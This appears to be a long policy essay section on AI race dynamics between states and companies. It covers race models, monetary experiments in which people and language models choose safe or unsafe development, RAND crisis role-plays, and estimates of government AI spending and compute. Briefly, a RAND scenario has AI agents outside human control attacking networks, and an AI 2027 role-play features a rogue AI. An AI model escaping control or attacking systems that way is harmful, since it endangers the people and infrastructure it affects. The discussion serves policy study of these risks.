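One reason to expect governments to be above the break-even point is Aschenbrenner's argument, which *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, that a country only months behind could be left behind permanently. On the other hand, a country that comes second keeps its nuclear weapons, and the winner's armed forces may need years to make use of a new system. A company can lose its customers much faster. In the model, the pace depends on what officials believe when they set it, so an exaggerated fear of falling behind would speed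 up the race as much as a justified one.

The break-even point also depends on how the model assigns danger to projects. Gan's main version assumes that, at any given research share, two projects are as dangerous in total as three, so each of the two is responsible for more of the danger. In an alternative version, each project adds a fixed amount of danger. The hurdle for two states is then 7.5%, takeoff lasts roughly 20 months, and a contest sensitivity only 1.1 times the commercial one is enough to cancel the slowdown. I would not put much weight on the ten months gained in the main version.

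### Whether fewer racers are safer

Other models differ on what happens when the number of racers falls. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources, which firms divide between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. By this reasoning, two state projects would be safer than a crowded industry with the same total resources.

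Above a critical number of firms, they also keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's three authors work, that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. That reasoning does not depend on the racers being companies.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, so taking money out of the industry should delay it. But when there are few firms, extra resources also make the outcome safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Cutting the budgets of two remaining projects could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrives. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can help by encouraging private competitors to slow down. That result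 depends on the project putting safety ahead of speed, which a defence ministry afraid of losing might not do.

A year earlier, Polborn (2025), one of the three, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about how the number of developers affects safety. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each player chooses how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful but may trigger a catastrophe for everyone. A single developer is relatively careful, two rivals are the most reckless, and further rivals make the outcome safer, because with many players a small relaxation is unlikely to decide who wins, while the harm of being wiped out is just as great.

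However, the chance of catastrophe differs little between two and three players. In Polborn's example, winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe. When strength is highly decisive, the formula gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two players and 39% with three. When strength is a tenth as decisive, the chances are about 7% and 6%. As in Gan's model, how decisive strength is matters far more than whether there are two players or three.

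Polborn also finds that the player who most wants to win determines how much risk everyone takes. The others gain nothing by being more careful, since the most reckless player already exposes them to the danger. If a security service wants to win more than any company does, shrinking the companies' prize won't make the race safer as long as the companies stay in it. Polborn opens with a state project, the Manhattan Project, whose leaders went ahead after estimating, with a precision Polborn calls "pure fantasy", that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was slightly under three in a million.

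Competition can delay deployment as well as hasten it. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms may deploy too early to gain an advantage, or wait to learn from a rival's experiments. Removing competitors would eliminate both effects.

### Losing the money for compute

So far, the two states have been assumed to have as much compute per project as the firms, and their compute has been assumed to grow just as fast. But investors pay for much of that growth, and a government might not replace their funding.

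Under Gan's equations, takeoff would last an estimated 32 months instead of 18 if compute stayed at its starting level and the research share stayed at 50%. If compute fell to a quarter of that level and stayed there, progress would be half as fast and takeoff would last about 63 months. If compute kept growing but doubled every year instead of every six months, takeoff would last 22 to 23 months.

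A secret military project has one advantage over a company because it would not have to serve customers. The firms in Gan's model use 45% of their compute for that. A state that put 95% of its compute into research could match a company's pace with a little over half as many chips.

| Case | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share | Compute per project | Takeoff (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms racing | 8.3 | 50% | Doubles every six months | 18 |
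| Three firms, no contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | Doubles every six months | 55 |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | Doubles every six months | 69 |
| Two states, same contest sensitivity | 5.0 | 11% | Doubles every six months | 27.7 |
| Two states, doubled contest sensitivity | 9.5 | 95% | Doubles every six months | 14.6 |
| Research share held at 50% | Not calculated | 50% | Frozen | 32 |
| Research share held at 95% | Not calculated | 95% | Frozen | 23 |
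| Research share held at 50% | Not calculated | 50% | Cut to a quarter, then frozen | 63 |
| Research share held at 95% | Not calculated | 95% | Cut to a quarter, then frozen | 46 |

Even two states racing as hard as possible would take 23 months with frozen compute, five months longer than the commercial race. So whether removing the commercial prize slows or speeds the takeoff depends on how decisive officials think an early arrival would be and how much of the lost compute they replace. The research share is fixed in the rows with frozen compute, although real developers would probably change it.

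Gan's timeline also starts only when AI can already automate machine-learning engineering. If investment collapsed before then, the time the project needed to reach that point would add to the figures in the table.

### A rival who does not slow down

Removing the commercial prize in one country leaves developers elsewhere with the same reasons to race. When one of the three firms in Gan's model slows to the pace that a common rule would set, the other two reduce their research share from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the improvement that the rule would bring if it bound all three. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in the model it would not slow the race.

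*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, models two countries directly. The follower starts six months behind and makes 81% of its initial progress by picking up what the leader has discovered. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of discoveries to pick up and needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

If the leading country's firms adopted the slow pace that was best for the three firms, the follower would now overtake them after about 13.6 months. To stay ahead, the leader has to put at least 0.85% of its compute into capability research. The best constant share that keeps it ahead is 2.5%, which lowers the worldwide probability of catastrophe from 80% to 57%. More than half of the remaining risk comes from the follower.

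Gan doesn't report the case in which the leading country instead stops completely at the start of takeoff and never resumes. The equations imply that the follower would then complete takeoff alone after about 48 months, compared with 18 for the leader at full speed. The delay of two and a half years is close to the "few years" in the usual objection. This estimate assumes that the follower depends heavily on the leader's discoveries. Gan inferred that dependence from the AI Futures Project's judgements about the size of the lead, and did not measure it.

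Gan assumes that each government values strategic control separately from the commercial prize. In Gan's example, control is worth four times as much as everything else a country gains by surviving, but Gan says that no evidence guides either number. The two-state calculation is unsettled for the same reason. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, also treats the racers as states, and starts by observing that the United States and China are accelerating investment while acknowledging the danger. Standard investment theory would predict that they wait.

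### When rivals hold back without being told to

Rivals might slow down because they fear racing, even if no government or treaty forces them to. "Pacing" means limiting the speed of frontier development without stopping it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when two firms would pace out of self-interest.

Each firm can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction, g, of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability improves.

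Whether firms race or pace themselves depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual, changing hazard. In the equilibria they study, firms that start level can't keep pacing permanently if the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), because either firm would do better by racing ahead. If the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last but all-out racing can't, because a leader would gain by pausing even against a rival that never slows. Between these two limits, either pacing or all-out racing can happen, and both firms would prefer pacing.

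In one example, where the limits are 0.5 and 1.0 and the effective hazard is 0.9, a leader that slows down against a rival committed to racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had kept racing. This small loss is enough to keep both firms racing if each expects the other to race.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, removing commerce could reduce the lower limit. Companies can all profit as AI improves, so α is well above β. Military advantage is mostly relative, so one side's gain largely cancels the other's, which brings β close to α. With α at 2, g at 0.5 and a constant hazard whenever AI is ahead of safety, raising β from 1 to 1.9 reduces the lower limit from 0.5 to 0.05, while the upper limit stays at 1.0. Two armed forces could then sustain pacing at much lower levels of danger than two companies could,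 because racing together would gain them almost nothing, but they could still end up racing. Some theorists go further and argue that well-informed states would prefer a mutual halt.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm improves its internal model and when its rival finds out, which lets a firm that cheats build a lead before the other responds. If safety research advances at half of top speed, a year of hidden racing produces a lead worth six months of full-speed progress, while two months produces a lead worth one month. Pacing can be sustained under any delay when the danger is very high, but only under a short enough delay when the danger is moderate.

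A classified military project would probably lengthen that delay because it has no public releases for a rival to study. Replacing companies with such projects would therefore weaken one of the conditions for restraint, even if restraint became more attractive because racing together brought smaller gains.

Armstrong and colleagues reached a different result about information. In their example with two teams at maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is one in two when nobody knows anyone's capability. It rises to two in three whether the teams know only their own capabilities or everyone's. Their teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other, so they can use information only to judge when a risk is worth taking. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that speeds up, if they notice in time. Two military programmes that last for years seem closer to Fudenberg and Koh's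 model.

Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during a mutual pause, so a secret project that starts later can move faster and leaves the other government less time to notice it. A follower that started cheating at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but one that started two years later would need only 5.7 months. In Gan's main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than it is worth to the two governments after about 19 months. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, that point would come after about 11 months. A collapse in commercial investment would probably slow the growth of compute and so give the two governments more time to detect a secret project.

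## Experiments in which people and AI models play out a race

Race models assume that developers weigh the danger against the prize and act on the result. Researchers have begun to test this assumption with simple games played for money and with role-play exercises in which experts advise a president during an AI crisis.

### A two-player race for £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked volunteers from the recruitment website Prolific to run rival companies in a race for "technological supremacy". They recruited 471 people, and 340 finished. Most were in their twenties or thirties, and 44% came from South Africa.

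In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe move took a player forward 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also earned more points each round. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. When they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

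Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. A winner who had played unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group. A winner who had done so in half the rounds had half that chance.

These rules strongly reward a little risk-taking, because one unsafe move is enough to beat an opponent who makes none. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, a player who always plays safe against a safe opponent ties and earns 59 points. A player who makes one unsafe move against that opponent wins outright and can expect about 103 points, after accounting for a setback risk of nearly 7%.

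After the first round, players chose the unsafe move 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had publicly registered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and it failed. So did their prediction that attitude to risk, measured by a choice among gambles in an earlier task, would affect how often people played unsafe. They added the 10% group later, and it had a much larger share of South Africans than the other groups, so the difference in risk may not fully explain the drop from 64% to 56%.

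The best predictor of unsafe play was the opponent's last move. The odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players were also more likely to switch to safe moves when their opponent had just played safe. If governments and companies copy each other in the same way, one reckless military programme could undo the caution that lower profits had brought to everyone else.

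Players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead, but this result is fragile. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of making an unsafe move by about a quarter. That estimate is statistically significant (p = 0.048) only when the analysis also accounts for each player's opening move. When a player had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was the opposite. Fernández Domingos and Han explored the effects of position and of the opponent's moves only after their registered predictions had failed.

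The rules also gave trailing players a reason to play unsafe, because a player who expected to lose faced no setback and earned 1.4 points more per round that way. An AI catastrophe would also harm the loser, so the game may exaggerate how reckless a trailing developer would be. It may also understate that recklessness, because a country that fears defeat has far more at stake than £2.

### Language models in the same race

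The following month, a team that included Fernández Domingos and Han gave the game to seven language models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares the models' first five rounds of play with people's. People made unsafe moves 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

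The models' play was also much more uniform than people's. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to group similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People's sequences fell into all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three and all of Opus 5's into two. Opus 5 responded to danger far more sharply than people did, playing unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

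The models also differed in which factors predicted their moves. In a statistical analysis that predicted each player's next move, the opponent's last move carried 48% of the weight for people, 51% for Sonnet 5, and only 4% for GPT-5-nano. The gap between the two players carried the most weight for GPT-5-nano.

Pham and colleagues found that a short description of the company's executive could change a model's play almost completely. They used six descriptions, ranging from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A simulated defence minister would therefore be about as reckless as the person writing the instructions wanted, so such simulations are poor evidence of what real ministers would do.

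A model can also produce plausible moves without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested for this in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It was right 97% of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22% when updating the state of the race and 17% when calculating expected earnings. They did not run this test on the other models.

In races with three, four and five players, the number of players had no consistent effect on safety. GPT-5-nano's unsafe play rose from 16% to 27% and then fell to 22%, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 83% and 87%. Adding players also changed the payoffs, so these results are weak evidence on whether two state projects would be safer than an industry with many competitors.

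### Experts playing governments

Neither game includes officials deciding whether the state should build AI. Role-play exercises do, including those run by the research organisation RAND. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of simulations with policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which ten to sixteen people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, meet for two hours. In many runs they play senior members of the US National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy. A facilitator acts as National Security Advisor, presents a crisis in two stages and asks the group what the president should do.

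The Two Moonshots scenario most closely resembles the race between states. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarise six runs of it in a report also titled *Infinite Potential*. Players first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence within twelve months. Then a leading American company announced that it had reached what it regarded as general intelligence, and asked for direct government support.

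Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to speed up the companies' work. Some suggested giving the laboratories access to sensitive or classified data. They also wanted a framework for cooperation between the government and AI companies. The published takeaways do not list taking over the company as a measure.

Players disagreed about how much arriving first would matter. Those who expected it to bring a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some American advantage for an understanding with China. In Gan's model, how fast two states race also depends largely on how much they believe arriving first matters.

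The scenario began with a successful company asking for help, so supporting it was the easy choice. If a tax had already driven its investors away, the same players might have funded a state laboratory, or felt less urgency because nobody in America was close to success.

In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, AI agents outside human control attacked the world's computer networks. Smith and colleagues report that across four runs, many players noted that AI specialists work mainly in private companies and that the government might need those companies' help to analyse the attack. A country that had shrunk its AI industry would have fewer specialists to call on, unless its government had hired them.

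Girven describes the exercises as "a growing empirical base" for understanding how people reason about AI policy. The exercises are better suited to finding problems than to predicting decisions. Smith and colleagues wanted to learn which information, capabilities and plans players wished they had. They left judgements about the best policies to later analysis of many more runs.

Other exercises give companies their own players. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a board game that takes four to five hours and typically has four teams, representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Its designers want to explore possible futures and also to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and that second aim may influence the lessons players draw.

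*AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI speeds up its own development and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027, also has a role-play version. *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk* recounts a session in which about a dozen people played roles including a US president, a chief of staff, a single representative of everyone who works on AI safety, and a rogue AI. Organisers have also tried versions in which the American or the Chinese government is unusually competent and worried about AI. Such a game can show what a worried government might achieve, but not how worried a government would be, because the organisers decide that in advance.

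These exercises do not estimate the chance of a government takeover, but a forecasting workshop did. In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five policy experts considered who would build the first AI system that makes AI research ten times faster. They gave a 34% chance that it would be a government-led project, assuming that someone in the United States builds the system by 2035. The organisers defined a project as government-led if the government decides when training starts and stops, and receives the finished model.

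Participants rated a consortium of laboratories under government leadership the most likely form, at 14%, followed by a single private contractor at 9%. Nationalising a company partway through the work and having a government laboratory build the system each got 4%. Participants put the chance of military or intelligence control at 46% if the project was government-led. Multiplying that average by the average chance of a government-led project gives roughly a 16% chance that the armed forces or intelligence agencies would control the first such system. Participants were very unsure, with an average 90% range of 11% to 61% for a government-led project.

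One reason the forecasters thought nationalisation so unlikely was that the government would probably prefer less coercive arrangements that let it draw on private talent. That reason would not apply if the companies had closed. The forecasts are for a world that still has a commercial AI industry, and a government laboratory could be much more likely without one.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tested whether removing commercial incentives slows or speeds military AI. In both race games, the players represented companies and the prize stayed at 100 points. The RAND exercises included companies that sought or supplied help, but no version removed their profits.

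Pham and colleagues retold the game as eight different stories without changing its rules. Qwen's unsafe play ranged from none to about a third, depending on the story. But Qwen failed the accompanying comprehension test, updating the state of the race correctly only 12.5% of the time, so its choices reveal little about how a player who understood the game would respond to a different motive. In another variation, they described executives who believed that rivals could gain only at each other's expense, which resembles military competition, although the executives still ran companies.

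In older contest experiments cited by Fernández Domingos and Han, people often took greater risks when more of the reward went to the winner. Reducing the winner's prize might therefore make AI developers more careful, but those experiments had no equivalent of the military rewards that would remain if commercial ones were removed.

To test the question directly, researchers could start every player with 100 points and vary the winner's bonus, which represents profit, and the loser's penalty, which represents military defeat.

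| Version | Winner's bonus | Loser's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Profit and security | 100 | 100 |
| Security only | 0 | 100 |
| Profit only | 100 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The comparison between "profit and security" and "security only" matters most. If unsafe play stayed about the same without the bonus, that would support the view that military rivalry alone can sustain a dangerous race. If it fell sharply, removing profit would look more useful. Comparing "security only" with "profit only" would show whether people take more risks to avoid defeat than to win the same amount of money. Half the groups could play as companies and half as governments, to separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of the story players are told.

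A setback should also hit both players, since a real catastrophe would. The researchers would also need to account for the small payments in each round. In the nine-round example, removing the prize cuts the gain from a single unsafe move from 44 points to 0.7, which is worth little more than a penny. If people still played unsafe for that amount, a desire to win would explain their choice better than profit.

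The test could be fairly small. If players vary as much as they did in the 2026 experiment, detecting a ten-percentage-point fall in unsafe play would take roughly 90 to 180 people per version, depending on how similarly the two players in a pair behave.

Even so, it would measure only how carefully people race once they have entered. Players in the existing game can't refuse to take part, and they don't have to raise money, hire engineers or buy chips. The objection that armed forces would build dangerous AI anyway is mostly about whether a government would pay to enter the race.

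Researchers could use role-play to study that decision. RAND could run Two Moonshots unchanged with some groups, and tell others that a tax had closed the leading American companies a year earlier. Each group would then choose how much public money to spend, who would run the programme and whether to approach China first. In August 2026 CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, recommended an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China's pursuit of general intelligence. That exercise could use the same design.

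Six runs would be too few to compare the versions. If 30% of groups funded a state programme in one version and 70% in the other, researchers would need about 20 groups per version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is a modest number for an organisation that has already run hundreds of these exercises.

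## Spending and computing power: could a military build frontier AI without a commercial industry?

To replace the commercial AI industry, a government would need far more money than armed forces have so far spent on AI. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds up the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon ($220 billion), Alphabet (up to $205 billion), Microsoft (about $170 billion), Meta (up to $145 billion) and SpaceX (up to $88 billion). The total, up to $828 billion, approaches the roughly $1 trillion that the United States is spending on defence this fiscal year.

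Much of this money goes to Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that its quarterly data-centre sales had reached $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier. The largest cloud and internet companies bought $60.1 billion of that, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), and smaller clouds, industrial firms and other businesses bought the rest. At that rate, Nvidia's data-centre customers spend about as much in six months as the Pentagon's base request for all research, development and testing in fiscal year 2027, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig puts at just under $220 billion.

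The Pentagon's AI requests are smaller, though they are growing quickly. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports a 2027 request of $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, including $46 billion for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal". OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and data centres. The Pentagon also wants $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics, DefenseScoop (2026) reports. A year earlier it asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*, although the two categories don't match exactly. Spending on drones speeds up military adoption but does little to help a ministry train a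 frontier model.

Congress may not provide all of this. The administration asked for $350 billion of its $1.5 trillion defence request through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass spending without opposition votes. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists AI among the priorities in that part of the request, which also includes $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy", according to the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request* (Rainey, 2026) reports that by late October officials and congressional staff were working on a smaller plan of about $1.1 trillion. Some of the items may survive, because the Senate's defence bill moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time reconciliation request into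 regular funding, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*.

Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, describes a similar shortfall. In June 2026 the president ordered the security agencies to adopt AI faster. The emergency budget request that followed was for $87.6 billion, including $21 billion to replenish munitions, but had no dedicated money for the AI software the orders called for. Lackey discloses working for a company that sells such software. The episode suggests that a defence ministry short of cash does not automatically put AI first. It is weaker evidence about a world without AI companies, because officials today can rent a good model for very little and do not need to pay for a new one.

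China publishes its total defence spending but not its spending on military AI, so its computing power is a better guide to what its armed forces could do.

### Who owns the computers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the government-owned share of total performance in a dataset of about 500 systems fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025. The private share rose from under 40% to about 80%, and systems with mixed ownership make up the remainder. The data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Companies disclose less than governments do, so the real shift may be larger, although the data would also miss a classified military machine.

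Governments kept building supercomputers, but the performance of leading public systems grew 1.9-fold a year, while that of leading company systems grew 2.7-fold. The two most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each, while xAI's Colossus had about $7 billion worth of hardware by March 2025.

In June 2022 the world's leading AI supercomputer was still Frontier, at the US government's Oak Ridge laboratory. Running at 40% of its peak speed for 100 days, it could have performed about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ that OpenAI needed to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. On paper, the US government therefore had enough computing power to train such a model, but it used Frontier for science. Companies trained these models because they expected to sell them. This is some evidence that governments don't always build frontier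 AI when they can, although in 2022 few officials had reason to think that a large language model would be worth a national laboratory's time.

The same change has happened in research. Universities' share of large machine-learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023, according to a study cited by Pilz and colleagues. A government could still pay for a very large project, but it would have to buy much of the expertise from companies. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) contrasts AI with earlier military technologies, which the federal government funded to meet security needs.

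### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, July 2025) estimates how much computing power the United States could gather if it spent a similar share of national income on AI as it did on the atomic bomb or the Moon landings. It assumes that the government starts the project and combines the private sector's computing resources. At its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of GDP, or about $122 billion a year in today's economy. The Apollo programme took 0.8%, or about $244 billion.

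They concluded that such a project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's and 500 times that of Grok 3, the largest run known when they wrote. Their first calculation uses the Apollo budget:

1. The government spends $244 billion a year for three years. Each year a dollar buys 30% more computing than the year before, so the total is worth about $974 billion at first-year prices.
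2. Hardware takes 80% of the money, or about $779 billion.
3. Each dollar buys 22 billion operations per second, the rate for Nvidia's H100 chip, which gives 1.7 × 10²² operations per second.
4. The chips run for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed, and work with less precise numbers that double the speed. The result is 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

With the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, the same steps give about 6 × 10²⁸.

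Berg and Ho's second calculation starts from Nvidia's sales. They project that American buyers would spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware anyway, and that the country would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. They estimate that this hardware would support a training run of around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Using the speed and utilisation from the first calculation reduces the estimate to about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, close to their headline figure.

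Electricity is the weakest part of the estimate. Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, which is more than New York City uses on average. They expected that 8.8 gigawatts of gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it. But Epoch AI's later figures show OpenAI using 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At that rate, 27 million would need about 29 gigawatts. Newer chips use less power for the same work, but they would have to be about four times as efficient as OpenAI's 2025 fleet to bring the total down to 7.4 gigawatts.

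Merging existing compute would have a large effect even if the government bought nothing. Berg and Ho thought it would multiply the computing power behind the largest project by four or five. The largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so merging would make runs of a given size possible about a year sooner. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 give a similar result. OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.00 million and SpaceX's 0.62 million. Their combined compute was 3.5 times OpenAI's, equal to about 11 months of growth at the same rate.

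### What has changed since July 2025

Companies now spend more than an Apollo-sized national project would cost. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts a defence budget of $1.07 trillion at 3.22% of GDP. Using the same GDP figure, the five companies' $828 billion is about 2.5% of GDP, or three times Apollo's share. Not all of that investment pays for AI, but if it disappeared and the government replaced it with an Apollo-sized programme, spending would fall by about two-thirds.

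A programme the size of Apollo would cost the equivalent of a quarter of the defence budget, and one the size of the Manhattan Project would cost an eighth. A government that was at war, or feared losing a war, might well pay that. In an ordinary year, it would mean cutting spending on ships, aircraft and salaries, which has organised defenders in Congress.

Developers rarely disclose the size of their largest training runs, but the computing power they hold sets an upper limit. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, OpenAI would have reached about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP if it had used all the computing power it had at the end of 2025 for a single 100-day run. Its actual runs must have been much smaller, because about half of its compute served customers in 2025, and most of its research compute went to experiments in 2024. So the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run was still far beyond the capacity of any one company at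 the start of 2026. But the chips for it were arriving quickly. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and that manufacturers had sold about 20 million.

Nearly everything in the estimate depends on commercial demand. Berg and Ho project Nvidia's sales from the purchases of companies that hope to profit from AI. Power companies planned many of the gas plants for the same companies' data centres. The 30% annual improvement in how much computing a dollar buys comes from chip designers who expect to sell millions of the next model. Over a short period, losing that improvement would be much less serious than a shortage of chips. If chips stopped improving altogether, the Apollo budget would still buy about three-quarters as much computing over three years as it would if they kept improving.

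Investors could also withdraw without any new tax. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that four of the five big spenders spent more cash than their operations brought in during the third quarter of 2026, and shares in the Nasdaq 100 companies lost over $1 trillion in a day, partly because of worry about this spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) found few signs of cutbacks. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the quarter. Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by only $5 billion, and did so because suppliers were late.

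### If the state seizes the computers soon after profits disappear

If the United States had taxed away AI profits at the end of 2025 and the government had taken over the country's data centres within a few months, it would have controlled roughly 12 million of the world's 16 million operating H100-equivalents. This estimate assumes a US share of about three-quarters, which was the country's share of AI supercomputer performance in Pilz and colleagues' data. In 100 days, the government could have used these existing chips for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 200 times the size of Grok 3's.

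Powering the machines would be cheap by military standards. At OpenAI's ratio of power to computing, they would use about 13 gigawatts, which would cost around $7 billion a year at six cents per kilowatt-hour. Replacing them would cost far more. Berg and Ho write off a chip's value over four years. At their H100 price of about $45,000 per chip, replacing a quarter of the fleet each year just to keep it the same size would cost roughly $135 billion annually, a slightly larger share of GDP than the Manhattan Project's.

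The government would also have to seize the right companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Taking over only OpenAI and Anthropic, as Schneier and Sanders propose, would give the state their models and some of their staff, but it would still have to rent most of the hardware. Merging the compute those two companies use would produce a project 1.7 times the size of OpenAI, an increase equal to only about four and a half months of growth. Taking the cloud companies' machines as well would bring the government into conflict with some of the richest firms in the world and cut off many businesses that use those machines for other work.

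Seizing all 12 million would give one project nearly seven times OpenAI's compute, equivalent to about 17 months of growth at four times a year. For the first year or so, the government could do larger training runs than any company would have done without the seizure. It would then fall behind if the seized fleet stayed the same size and the commercial industry would otherwise have kept growing fourfold a year. After three years, the government's largest possible run would be about a ninth the size of the one the industry could have done.

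So a quick seizure could bring dangerous AI sooner if the technology is already close, and delay it if several more years of growth are needed. Even in the first year, capability would increase less than computing power. Berg and Ho note that very large training runs need a series of smaller trials, which take time however many chips are available. In Gan's race model, seven times as much research compute would make progress only about 2.6 times as fast.

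### If the investment stopped years earlier

If investors had given up on AI at the end of 2022 and the government decided in 2027 to build frontier AI with an Apollo-sized budget, it would find little computing power to seize. Even OpenAI had only about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, after another year of investment.

The government could afford far more chips than it could get. Its hardware budget of about $195 billion a year would buy 4.3 million H100s, but Pilz and colleagues cite public estimates that Nvidia shipped only about 500,000 in 2023. If the factories could restart at that rate, the first year's chips would cost only about $22 billion.

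Pilz and colleagues cite a forecast that worldwide production of AI chips could grow between 1.3-fold and twofold a year until 2030. The government would have 2 million H100s after three years at the slower rate, or 3.5 million at the faster rate. Reaching the 12 million it could have seized in the other case would take about eight years at the slower rate. It would take about five at the faster rate, because the budget would start to limit purchases in the fifth year. These figures ignore chips that wear out.

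| Who has the chips | H100-equivalents (millions) | Largest run in 100 days (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 30 times |
| Five leading laboratories merged | 6.1 | 4.2 × 10²⁸ | 105 times |
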